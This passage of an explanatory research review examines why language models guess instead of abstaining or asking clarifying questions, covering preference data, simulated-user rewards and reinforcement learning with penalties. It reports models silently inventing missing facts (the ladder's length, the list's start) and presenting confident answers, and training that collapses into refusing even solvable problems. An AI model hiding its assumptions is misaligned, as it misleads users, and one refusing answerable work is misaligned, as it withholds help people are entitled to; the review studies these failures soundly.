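The reasoning itself often contains doubt. One problem asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is three metres above the ground, but leaves out the ladder's length and the speed of its base. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote "maybe the user forgot to include the ladder's length?" It tried a length of five metres and then six. It also assumed that option B was correct and looked for a ladder that would fit. Its final answer was option B, 6√2 metres per second, with no mention of a missing length, so a user who read only the answer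 would not know that it relied on an assumption.

The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the reasoning as well as the answer. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose probes detected unanswerable problems that the models still answered. But precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate) fell, particularly for s1.1, whose developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Its reasoning also expresses doubt about problems it can solve, so copying every doubt into the final answer would make it hedge needlessly.

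The test may also have exaggerated the drop for s1.1. Kirichenko and colleagues limited its reasoning to about 4,000 tokens, then added "Final Answer:" for the model to complete. A model continuing from those words is surely less likely to ask how long the ladder is.

More reasoning didn't help s1.1 to abstain. As Kirichenko and colleagues raised its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention rate stayed level on one set of maths problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent trend on graduate-level science questions with the context removed, abstaining 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. It averaged 66% over the whole benchmark, the same as Llama 3.3, so reasoning models aren't necessarily bad at abstaining.

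All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Wen and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 suggest that newer models still have the problem, though those results come from very different tasks.

A system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request, can recover some of the lost abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that told models to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified and not to assume what the user meant. Both the ordinary and the reasoning models abstained more often with it, without a significant loss of precision. Finetuning had evidently made answering the default but left the models able to abstain.

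## Preference data: how raters mark questions down, and a different way to label

Preference optimisation made the Tülu 3 models abstain more often, but Lambert and colleagues had deliberately included requests that call for abstention in their preference data. With ordinary preference data, the effect on clarifying questions depends on which replies the raters like. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) were probably the first to measure that effect, in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They trained an open model on a popular preference dataset, and the longer they trained it, the less its choices about when to ask matched people's.

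### Asking often and asking in the right place

People in conversation keep checking that they have understood each other. Shaikh and colleagues counted three ways of doing so, which they call grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions that ask for more, and acknowledgements such as "I see". In one English lesson, a student said that she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 was given the same conversation and congratulated her on a big responsibility.

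The comparison covered three kinds of conversation, with 100 of each: English lessons, emotional support, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. Each time the teacher, helper or persuader was about to speak, a model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both the human and the model messages. On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act.

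Most of that gap has little to do with ambiguity. Shaikh and colleagues sampled places where a person had used a grounding act and the model had not. Of the omissions they could classify, 44% were acknowledgements that show empathy and 17% were clarifying questions. People rarely asked clarifying questions either. They did so in 3.8% of the teachers' messages and 3.1% of the helpers', compared with 0.6% and 0% for GPT-3.5.

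A model could close this gap by asking at random, which would annoy users without helping them. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also measured agreement, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person asks a clarifying question on 10 of 100 turns, and three models take the same turns.

| Model | Questions asked | Asked where the person did | κ |
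|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks at random | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks seldom, but well | 5 | 5 | 0.64 |

The last model matches the person on 95 turns, since both ask on 5 and neither asks on 90. Expected chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86, so κ is 0.09 / 0.14 ≈ 0.64. The second model asks twice as often and is no better than the one that never asks.

To see where the gap comes from, Shaikh and colleagues finetuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of model-written conversations, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with ratings from GPT-4. They saved ten checkpoints in each stage and tested them on the emotional-support conversations. More SFT made no difference to agreement, but more DPO lowered it for all three grounding acts. The correlation between DPO training steps and agreement on clarifying questions was −0.78.

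Yet clarifying questions rose from 0.47% of the model's messages before DPO to 0.93% after it, while κ fell from 0.12 to 0.10. If we take these figures at face value, preference training added questions where the helper hadn't asked any.

These last figures are based on very few questions. With 100 conversations of 22 messages each, the helper speaks about 1,100 times at most, so the model asked roughly five clarifying questions before DPO and ten after it. The margins of error on κ are larger than κ. The trend over ten checkpoints is firmer evidence, but it comes from a single training run, which started from the SFT checkpoint with the highest agreement. That checkpoint probably scored high partly by chance, so part of the later decline may be regression to the mean.

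A second set of models, called Archangel, makes the result more believable. These are versions of Llama 7B that other researchers trained on a mixture of real human feedback, some with DPO and some with PPO, an older method that uses a reward model. The table gives their results for clarifying questions on the same conversations, where the human helpers asked them in 3.05% of messages.

| Llama 7B | Asked a clarifying question | κ |
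|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.01% | 0.14 |
| After SFT | 2.24% | 0.14 |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.11% | 0.05 |
| After SFT and PPO | 2.58% | 0.07 |

Agreement fell by more than half with both methods, but the number of questions hardly changed, and with PPO it rose. Shaikh and colleagues' claim that preference optimisation makes grounding acts rarer holds for the average over the three acts, but not for clarifying questions with PPO, or with DPO on Mistral. Their results suggest that preference training harms how well a model judges when to ask more than it reduces how often the model asks, though Mistral already asked almost no questions after SFT.

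Prompting had a similar fault. When a system prompt told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions where necessary but not to overdo it, the model went from asking none to asking them in 1.2% of its messages, and its agreement with the human helpers was slightly worse than chance. It also asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, 50% more often than the human helpers did.

### What raters and reward models prefer

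Shaikh and colleagues then looked for a cause in the training data. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. (They also give 18.35% as the figure for the whole dataset, which is probably a slip.) Questions were also uncommon in the SFT data, appearing in 11.83% of the UltraChat samples.

Since every pair has one preferred and one rejected response, a response containing a question lost 18.35 / (13.77 + 18.35) ≈ 57% of the time. This is a mild dislike, and it may not be a dislike of clarifying questions, because the count includes any question, such as "Would you like another example?" at the end of a full answer. Responses with questions may also have lost for other reasons, for instance if weaker models wrote more of them.

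A mild dislike can still have a large effect, because DPO amplifies it. Suppose a direct answer beats a question in a share w of comparisons. The DPO loss is lowest when

new odds = old odds × (w / (1 − w))^(1/β),

where the odds are those of answering rather than asking, and β sets how closely training holds the model to its starting point. With w = 0.57 and β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of answering grow about 17-fold. A model that used to ask half the time would end up asking about once in 18 requests. This assumes that the replies differ in nothing else and that training continues until the loss stops falling. In practice other differences between the responses must matter more, because Mistral's clarifying questions didn't become rarer at all and its follow-up questions fell only from 20% of messages to 16%.

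Human raters also lean slightly towards direct answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predict which response wins, without choosing the features in advance. They converted the difference between the two responses in each pair into a short list of features, had a language model describe each one in words, and estimated its effect on the win rate while holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, a collection of human ratings from Anthropic and part of the Archangel mixture, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised the win rate by 7 percentage points. This feature occurred in 24% of pairs. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting, instead of answering directly, lowered the win rate by 14 points.

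So if the effect is symmetrical, direct advice beats a question about 53 or 54 times in 100. Movva and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether raters chose responses because of these features, but that a model can learn a feature from the data either way. Raters elsewhere had somewhat different preferences. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers did 8 points better. In the Community Alignment dataset, saying that the answer depended on the person's circumstances made almost no difference.

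No study seems to have tested directly whether current reward models score clarifying questions too low. The closest is *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard benchmark. It added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers, though the hedged ones are more honest. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

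Raters in the HH-RLHF data punished uncertainty twice as heavily as questions, which suggests that a clarifying question might fare better than a hedged reply, even though a hedged reply at least contains an answer. Someone would have to run the test with questions to find out.

The bias against hedging was easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues used a method similar to the one Anthropic's researchers used for persona vectors to find a direction for hedging in the reward models' activations, then removed it. The corrected models scored plain answers higher on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. A similar correction might reduce the bias against clarifying questions, but it wouldn't enable a reward model to identify which questions will lead to a better answer.

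### A rater who sees only one turn

When asked "Who is the highest paid football player?" in May 2024, GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Google's Gemini named Joe Burrow, who plays American football. Neither asked which sport the user meant. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) uses this example to argue that the problem lies in how people label preference data.

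A rater who follows the NFL compares "Joe Burrow", a complete and correct answer, with "Do you mean American football or soccer?", which leaves the request unanswered. The question becomes useful only after the user replies, but the rater has to judge it before then. A soccer fan would reject "Joe Burrow" but might well choose "Cristiano Ronaldo" over the question. Each rater can therefore have a good reason to prefer a direct answer, even though no single answer suits both.

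Zhang and colleagues present this as speculation. Their alternative is to let the conversation continue before anyone judges it, and they call the resulting labels double-turn preferences. People could in principle do the labelling, but in the experiments models simulated the users.

The procedure starts from a question for which human annotators gave one or more answers, and creates one simulated user for each distinct answer. The model being trained proposes six clarifying questions, and another version of it gives a direct answer. For each clarifying question, every simulated user writes a reply that fits the answer that user wants. A further model reads the original question, the clarifying question and the reply, and gives a final answer. If that matches what the user wanted, the user's score is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The clarifying question gets the average score,

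score = (1/k) Σ match(final answer for user i, answer that user i wants),

where k is the number of users. The direct answer gets its score in the same way, except that all users receive the same answer. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins. The rankings then become pairs for DPO.

With one NFL fan and one soccer fan, three possible replies to the football question would score as follows.

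| First reply | NFL fan ends up with | Soccer fan ends up with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Joe Burrow." | Joe Burrow (right) | Joe Burrow (wrong) | 0.5 |
| "American football or soccer?" | Joe Burrow (right) | Cristiano Ronaldo (right) | 1 |
| "Do you mean this year?" | Joe Burrow (right) | Joe Burrow (wrong) | 0.5 |

Both fans say yes to the last question, so their answers don't identify the sport and the model has to guess. This question scores the same as the direct answer, which wins ties. Training therefore favours the useful question most, then the direct answer, then the useless question. If both users were NFL fans, all three replies would score 1 and the direct answer would win.

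The tie rule sets the penalty for asking a question only just above zero. If nine out of ten users wanted Joe Burrow, the direct answer would score 0.9 and the useful question 1, so the question would rank higher even though nine users had to answer it unnecessarily. In the rule from the first section, (q − p)(1 + L) > c, this amounts to setting L to zero and c to almost zero. The method also assigns exactly one user to each listed answer, however few people would mean it.

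### Where the gains came from

Zhang and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They first finetuned each model on 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4. Then they ran DPO on each model's own questions, ranked in one of two ways. In the single-turn version, the scores came from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of ordinary replies. In the double-turn version, they came from the simulated conversations.

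The test set was 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, which lists the possible answers to each question. Of these, 788 have one answer and 1,172 have several, with an average of 3.7. The scores are F1, which is high only if the model's answers are mostly right and cover most of the listed ones. A model that asked a clarifying question first had to give each simulated user the answer that user wanted.

| Model | What it does | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
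|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Answers directly | 25.4 | 16.8 | 21.1 |
| Llama 2 | Asks, single-turn labels | 31.0 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 | Asks, double-turn labels | 38.3 | 28.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | Answers directly | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3 | Asks, single-turn labels | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3 | Asks, double-turn labels | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | Answers directly | 26.1 | 16.8 | 21.1 |
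| Gemma | Asks, single-turn labels | 33.9 | 25.7 | 29.5 |
| Gemma | Asks, double-turn labels | 40.7 | 28.6 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels beat single-turn labels by about 5 points for each model. The gain was around 7 points on clear questions and between 2.5 and 5 on ambiguous ones, which is odd because clear questions don't need clarifying.

Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that clarifying questions help models find the right answer in general. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user gives hints, since the program gives it the answer so that it can write a fitting reply. A model that isn't sure who wrote a song could ask, "Do you mean the singer or someone outside the band?", and the simulated user's reply would help it work out the answer. A real user who knew enough to reply wouldn't have needed to ask who wrote the song. In testing, Zhang and colleagues threw out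 replies that contained the answer itself, but the remaining replies could still narrow it down.

The training data probably encouraged this. It came from the open-domain version of Natural Questions, where only about 10% of the training questions have more than one distinct answer. The other 90% had a single simulated user. For those, a clarifying question could beat the direct answer only if the direct answer was wrong and the user's reply led the model to the correct one, so the method rewarded questions that drew out hints.

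The comparison also doesn't test the original diagnosis. Both trained versions in the table always ask, so the Starling reward model never compared a question with an answer. Its poor results show only that it is bad at judging which question to ask. The evidence from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF makes it likely that it also scores answers above questions.

Another practical weakness is that one model asked the questions and another gave the final answers, whereas a normal assistant would need to do both. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two models, Llama 2's overall score fell from 32.8 to 28.7, barely above the score of the single-turn version with separate models. Llama 3 and Gemma lost only 2 or 3 points.

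### Learning when to ask

A model that always asks would frustrate users, so Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that could either ask or answer. With finetuning alone, Llama 2 asked a clarifying question on about 12% of the test questions. Adding double-turn preferences raised this to 56%, and raised the rate for Llama 3 and Gemma from around 40% to around 60%. Accuracy also improved by 1 to 4 F1 points.

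The models were much worse at choosing when to ask. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 on deciding whether to answer directly, counting a direct answer as the right choice only if the question was clear and the model knew the answer. It got 61.9% of these decisions right, compared with 60.1% for a method that prompts the model to reason about ambiguity first. That is a relative gain of 3%, which matches the improvement reported in their abstract.

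Llama 2 did worse when judged against the human labels for ambiguity. It was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for deciding at random and 59.0% for a separately trained classifier. Always asking would have been right 60% of the time, because 60% of the test questions were ambiguous.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the human labels are the wrong target, since asking about an ambiguous question is pointless if the model can't use the answer. This is reasonable, and close to the rule Tang and colleagues later based on which readings a model knows. But the model's choice of when to ask improved accuracy only modestly. Llama 2's F1 was 21.3 after finetuning alone and 24.3 after training with double-turn preferences. It was 23.4 when the preference-trained model asked at random, with the same share of direct answers. So about 70% of the gain came from asking more often or asking better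 questions, and about 30% from asking at the right time. In the experiments of Shaikh and colleagues, preference training had damaged the ability to time questions well.

### Looking further ahead

Double-turn labels stop after one reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations about writing documents, programming and mathematics. Their reward for a reply is the average quality of the conversations that might follow it:

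reward(reply) = E[quality of the whole conversation | conversation so far, reply]

GPT-4o-mini simulates a user with a hidden goal, and the program continues the conversation for a few turns from each candidate reply to estimate the reply's average quality. Quality is the success of the final result, minus a penalty for the number of tokens the user has to read and write, plus another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Unlike double-turn labels, this measure counts the extra reading and writing that a question requires of the user.

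One of their cases shows the single-turn problem. A user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the function but also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, though the user had asked for neither. Another reply asks about these choices first. A model that rated helpfulness scored the first reply higher. Both replies scored zero on a check of whether the code worked, since the first had the wrong code and the second had none. Only the reward based on the next two or three turns was clearly higher for the question, which led to code that passed all the tests. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, but it matches what Zhang and colleagues had suspected about raters.

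Wu and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and compared it with the original model under a prompt that encouraged questions. The share of maths problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of working programs from 11% to 13%. The rating for interactivity on documents rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, but the reward was based partly on interactivity. On documents, the model did worse on every measure when the reward had the same components but no simulated future turns.

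They also gave the model trained on programming a quite different task, a set of questions about short passages, some clear and some ambiguous.

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

The habit of asking carried over clearly from code to reading, but much of the asking was unnecessary. The trained model was about twice as likely to ask about an ambiguous question as about a clear one, hardly better than the 1.7 times for the model it started from. GPT-4o asked far less often, but it was three and a half times as likely to ask about an ambiguous question as a clear one.

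Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also tested their model on people. They paid 201 crowd workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original Llama, and finished 10.4% sooner. The Llama that had only been prompted to ask was the slowest of the three, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". The trained model also made one participant repeat information they had already given. These results are good evidence that the benefit isn't limited to simulated users. But the participants started with only a rough idea of what they wanted and had to stay for at least eight turns, so they were probably more patient with questions than most users are.

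People differ in how many questions they will tolerate, and later work tries to make a model's rate of asking adjustable. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model under a range of penalties for asking and for giving several answers at once. Before this training, the model asked too many questions on AmbigQA when given a suitable prompt. Afterward, it answered directly more often and asked mainly when requests were ambiguous, and its average reward improved at every penalty setting.

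These newer tests also show a difference between how often a model asks and how often it is right to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chooses correctly between asking and answering on 84% of all instructions, vague or not. Some of the methods it compares ask about equally often but differ considerably in how often they are right to ask. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a test that penalizes each extra turn, a reasoning model called K2-Think V2 reached the right answer fairly often but asked so many questions that its total score was strongly negative.

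GPT-4.1 came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro in that test, with a score close to the best possible. The same model asked for clarification on about 0.3% of ambiguous questions when Su and Cardie told it to answer directly. It evidently can judge when a question is worth asking if the task allows one. Ordinary use may seldom allow one, since *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) still describes clarifying questions from language models as scarce in practice.

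## Reinforcement learning on problems that always have an answer

A rater who compares two replies can choose the one that asks a question. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores only the final answer, so a question gets no reward, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring explains why models still guess despite years of work on making them truthful. They write mainly about benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to training rewards.

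### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a chance p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining or asking, so it should guess whenever p is above zero. Even a model that has no information about someone's birthday should name a date, because the guess has a 1/365 chance of being right.

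Nearly all the popular benchmarks work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten, and only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses a model to grade replies to real requests out of 10. Even there, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, while an answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show what accuracy alone rewards. These are their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

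| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini got a higher share of questions right than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would be enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy was not due to having less knowledge. When the prompt said that only correct answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, it got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

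Kalai and colleagues propose giving partial credit t for abstaining and stating the scoring in the prompt. A guess is then worthwhile only if p is greater than t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t leaves 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for an error of

L = t/(1 − t).

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 60% confidence, a guess has an expected score of 0.6 in the version without a penalty, less than the 0.75 for abstaining. In the penalty version, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, below the 0 for abstaining. At 80% confidence, the expected scores are 0.8 without the penalty and 0.2 with it, so the model should answer in both versions. The formula treats a request for more context as a kind of abstention, so asking for the dog's weight would earn 0.75 in the version without a penalty, the same as "I don't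 know".

To see whether this would change what developers adopt, Kalai and colleagues tried a check on four frontier models released in 2025. Each model answers a question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the average SimpleQA score without and with the check.

| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | No penalty, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
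|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score on ordinary accuracy, even though it reduces wrong answers. When the scoring is stated, the check helps every model. The gains in the middle column are less impressive than they look because the model there chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

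Stating the penalty also helped without the check. When each error lost a point, GPT-5 scored 0.05 if the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 if it did. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, so knowing the penalty didn't stop them from overrating their answers.

### What error-free text can't prevent

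Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining can lead a model to make things up even when the training text has no errors and plenty of "I don't know", so confident training data isn't the only cause.

Suppose 70% of the texts that mention someone's birthday give the correct date and 30% say it isn't known. A pretrained model learns to match these proportions, much as Kang and colleagues' models matched the shares of B and C. When asked about a person whose birthday it has never seen, the model will name a date about 70% of the time, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

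The proof turns the language model into a judge of whether statements are valid. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − corrections.

The corrections are small when false statements far outnumber valid ones (364 wrong birthdays for each right one) and when the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound is roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

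This limits how much finetuning data can explain. A model can invent a birthday before any developer has shown it a confident answer to a vague request. Later training determines whether the tendency persists. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author of this work, says that such training could in principle reduce these errors to zero. A model that always says "I don't know" makes none, though it is badly calibrated. The proof also concerns facts missing from the training text, which is a different problem from a weight missing from a request.

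### Learning to guess from solvable problems

Kalai and colleagues did not train any models, but Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested RLVR's effects directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition maths problems with known answers, and measured how often each model refused unanswerable questions before and after training.

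They also made a dataset of unanswerable problems called SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) by having OpenAI's o3-mini edit problems from DeepScaleR. The model could delete a necessary fact, make one vague ("more than 20 white pebbles" instead of 20), add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or cut the question itself. It could also decline to edit a problem if no edit seemed suitable.

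In one of the original problems, consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, from a list that runs up to 69. The edited problem omits the starting number. After ordinary training, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. That fits if the list runs from 27 to 44, but 7 still fits too. The model's final answer gave no hint that it had made up the length of the list.

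The reward had two ways to earn a point:

- a correct answer to a solvable problem
- "I don't know" in reply to an unanswerable problem

Everything else earned 0. Ordinary training contained only DeepScaleR's problems, so "I don't know" never earned anything.

Refusals fell in all four models. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable maths word problems labelled by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% after it. The other three ended at 0% or 1%. Averaged over three tests, the models started with refusal rates between 0 and about 20%, although every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. The paper's headline fall of more than 80% is relative to these low starting rates, so the change is less dramatic than that figure suggests.

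The result is still important for understanding where guessing comes from. The Tülu 3 data left open whether models learn to guess from vague requests with confident answers or from clear requests with correct ones. DeepScaleR presumably contains very few problems with missing information, so these models had hardly any bad examples to copy, yet they became more likely to guess. Filtering out confident answers to incomplete problems would therefore have removed almost nothing.

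### Replacing a tenth of the problems

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training, replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions. The table gives percentages after ordinary training and then after training with SUM.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Refused unanswerable questions* | | | | |
| UMWP (maths) | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 79 | 0 → 4 |
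| SUM test set (maths) | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 1 |
| SelfAware (facts) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 1 → 70 | 16 → 35 |
| *Solved answerable problems* | | | | |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 83 → 79 | 80 → 80 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 43 → 40 | 70 → 70 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 11 → 9 | 23 → 22 |
| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 19 | 17 → 17 |
| AMC23 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 15 → 12 | 57 → 47 |

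The change is very large for the three larger models, and the new problems must have caused it because everything else in the training stayed the same. The 1.5B model hardly learned to refuse until it had more examples. With 30% of the data replaced, it refused about 90% of the time.

A 1% share of unanswerable problems barely helped any model. It gave each model about 2,000 attempts at them over the whole run. A model that refuses once in a hundred attempts would earn a reward for only about 20 refusals.

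Shi and colleagues call the loss in accuracy minimal. Each model lost a modest 2 to 4 points on average across the five answerable tests. The three Qwen models lost more on AMC23, between 7 and 10 points, but that test has only 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems. The largest drop was in the 1.5B model, which had barely learned to refuse and lost almost nothing on the other tests, so some of these drops are probably noise. The loss on GSM8K is less likely to be noise because that test has 1,320 problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve 15% of them, up from 10%.

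Under this reward, we should expect some loss of accuracy on answerable problems. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and s the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. The average reward is u for "I don't know" and (1 − u)s for an attempt. If the model can't tell which kind of problem it has, u is the share of unanswerable problems in training. At u = 0.1, refusing has the higher average reward whenever s is below 0.11, which is true only of very hard problems. At u = 0.5, refusing has the higher average reward on every problem the model isn't certain to solve. At that share, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45%. The table doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers, so we can't tell how many of the lost points were refusals, which would do users less harm than wrong answers.

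The data also had faults. Two of the authors checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged 87% correct, with only moderate agreement. Some of the problems in the other 13% presumably still had answers, so training sometimes rewarded a model for giving up on them.

### Does the caution carry over?

SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are. Qwen2.5-7B's jump from 1% to 94% is striking because the unanswerable training examples were all maths problems. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge.

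The evidence for that is weak, because they tested no factual questions that do have answers. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would score 100% on SelfAware. The results rule out such blanket refusal in mathematics, since the same model refused 81% of UMWP and solved 88% of GSM8K. Testing it on answerable questions about capitals and birthdays would have settled the matter for facts.

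Another limit is that every prompt told the model which words to use if it didn't know, and only those words counted as a refusal. A model that asked where the list of numbers started would have earned no reward. Without the instruction, the model might also go back to guessing. A model trained this way might answer the dog's owner with "I don't know", which is safer than a made-up dose but doesn't tell her that the weight is missing. Later work builds on the idea. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains on SUM and adds clarification after the refusal, and *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewards a question more than a refusal.

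### Penalties for wrong answers

Developers can also change the reward instead of the problems, as Kalai and colleagues' formula suggests. A common choice is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) shows that under this reward, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 0.5. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that models soon almost stop abstaining if the reward treats abstentions as errors, but still abstain sometimes under the three-way reward.

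In theory, a larger penalty should make a model more careful about each question. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this in *Honesty Is a Race* with a 1.5B Qwen model on GSM8K. Before training, the model was right on 70% of the questions it answered.

| Penalty L | Threshold L/(1 + L) | Problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 97% and 99% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 97% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 94% |
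| 9.4 | 0.90 | 1% or less (two runs) |

The penalty mostly determined whether the model answered at all, rather than which problems it answered. At 9.4, the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems that it had solved eight times out of eight before training. At 2.9, it still answered most of those it had solved no more than five times out of eight. With the lower penalty, answering was worthwhile once overall accuracy exceeded 0.75. Accuracy started below that threshold but passed it within 40 training steps, before the model had learned to abstain. With the highest penalty, the threshold was 0.90, and accuracy reached at most 0.80 before the model stopped answering.

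The model stops answering for good because of how GRPO, the training algorithm used here, works. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. Once every attempt is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and no attempt is strengthened. *KARL* (2026) describes the same irreversible collapse with the milder three-way reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calls its own results on the problem "the dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' programme. The formula gives what a model should do under a given penalty, but training may not produce that behaviour.

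Kalai and colleagues want to go beyond a fixed penalty and train one model that adjusts to whatever threshold the prompt states. An earlier attempt to do this failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a convincing reason. Standard GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four wrong attempts and four abstentions, an error penalty of 1 gives an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the wrong attempts get −1 and the abstentions +1. A penalty of 9 gives an average of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so the results are again −1 and +1, and the size of the penalty has no effect.

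He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate. As the target stated in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. Changing the target gave real control over the model's behavior, though accuracy was still 9 points below the highest target.

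### Does shorter reasoning help?

Reasoning models often notice that something is missing and then carry on, as Kirichenko and colleagues saw with the sliding ladder. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models needed at most about a quarter of their chain of thought to identify the missing information and wasted the rest. Some models then estimated it, for example by deciding what a common number of students on a campus would be. In a small study, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

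The remedy is a reward called SURE, which pays a model for stopping once it has found the gap:

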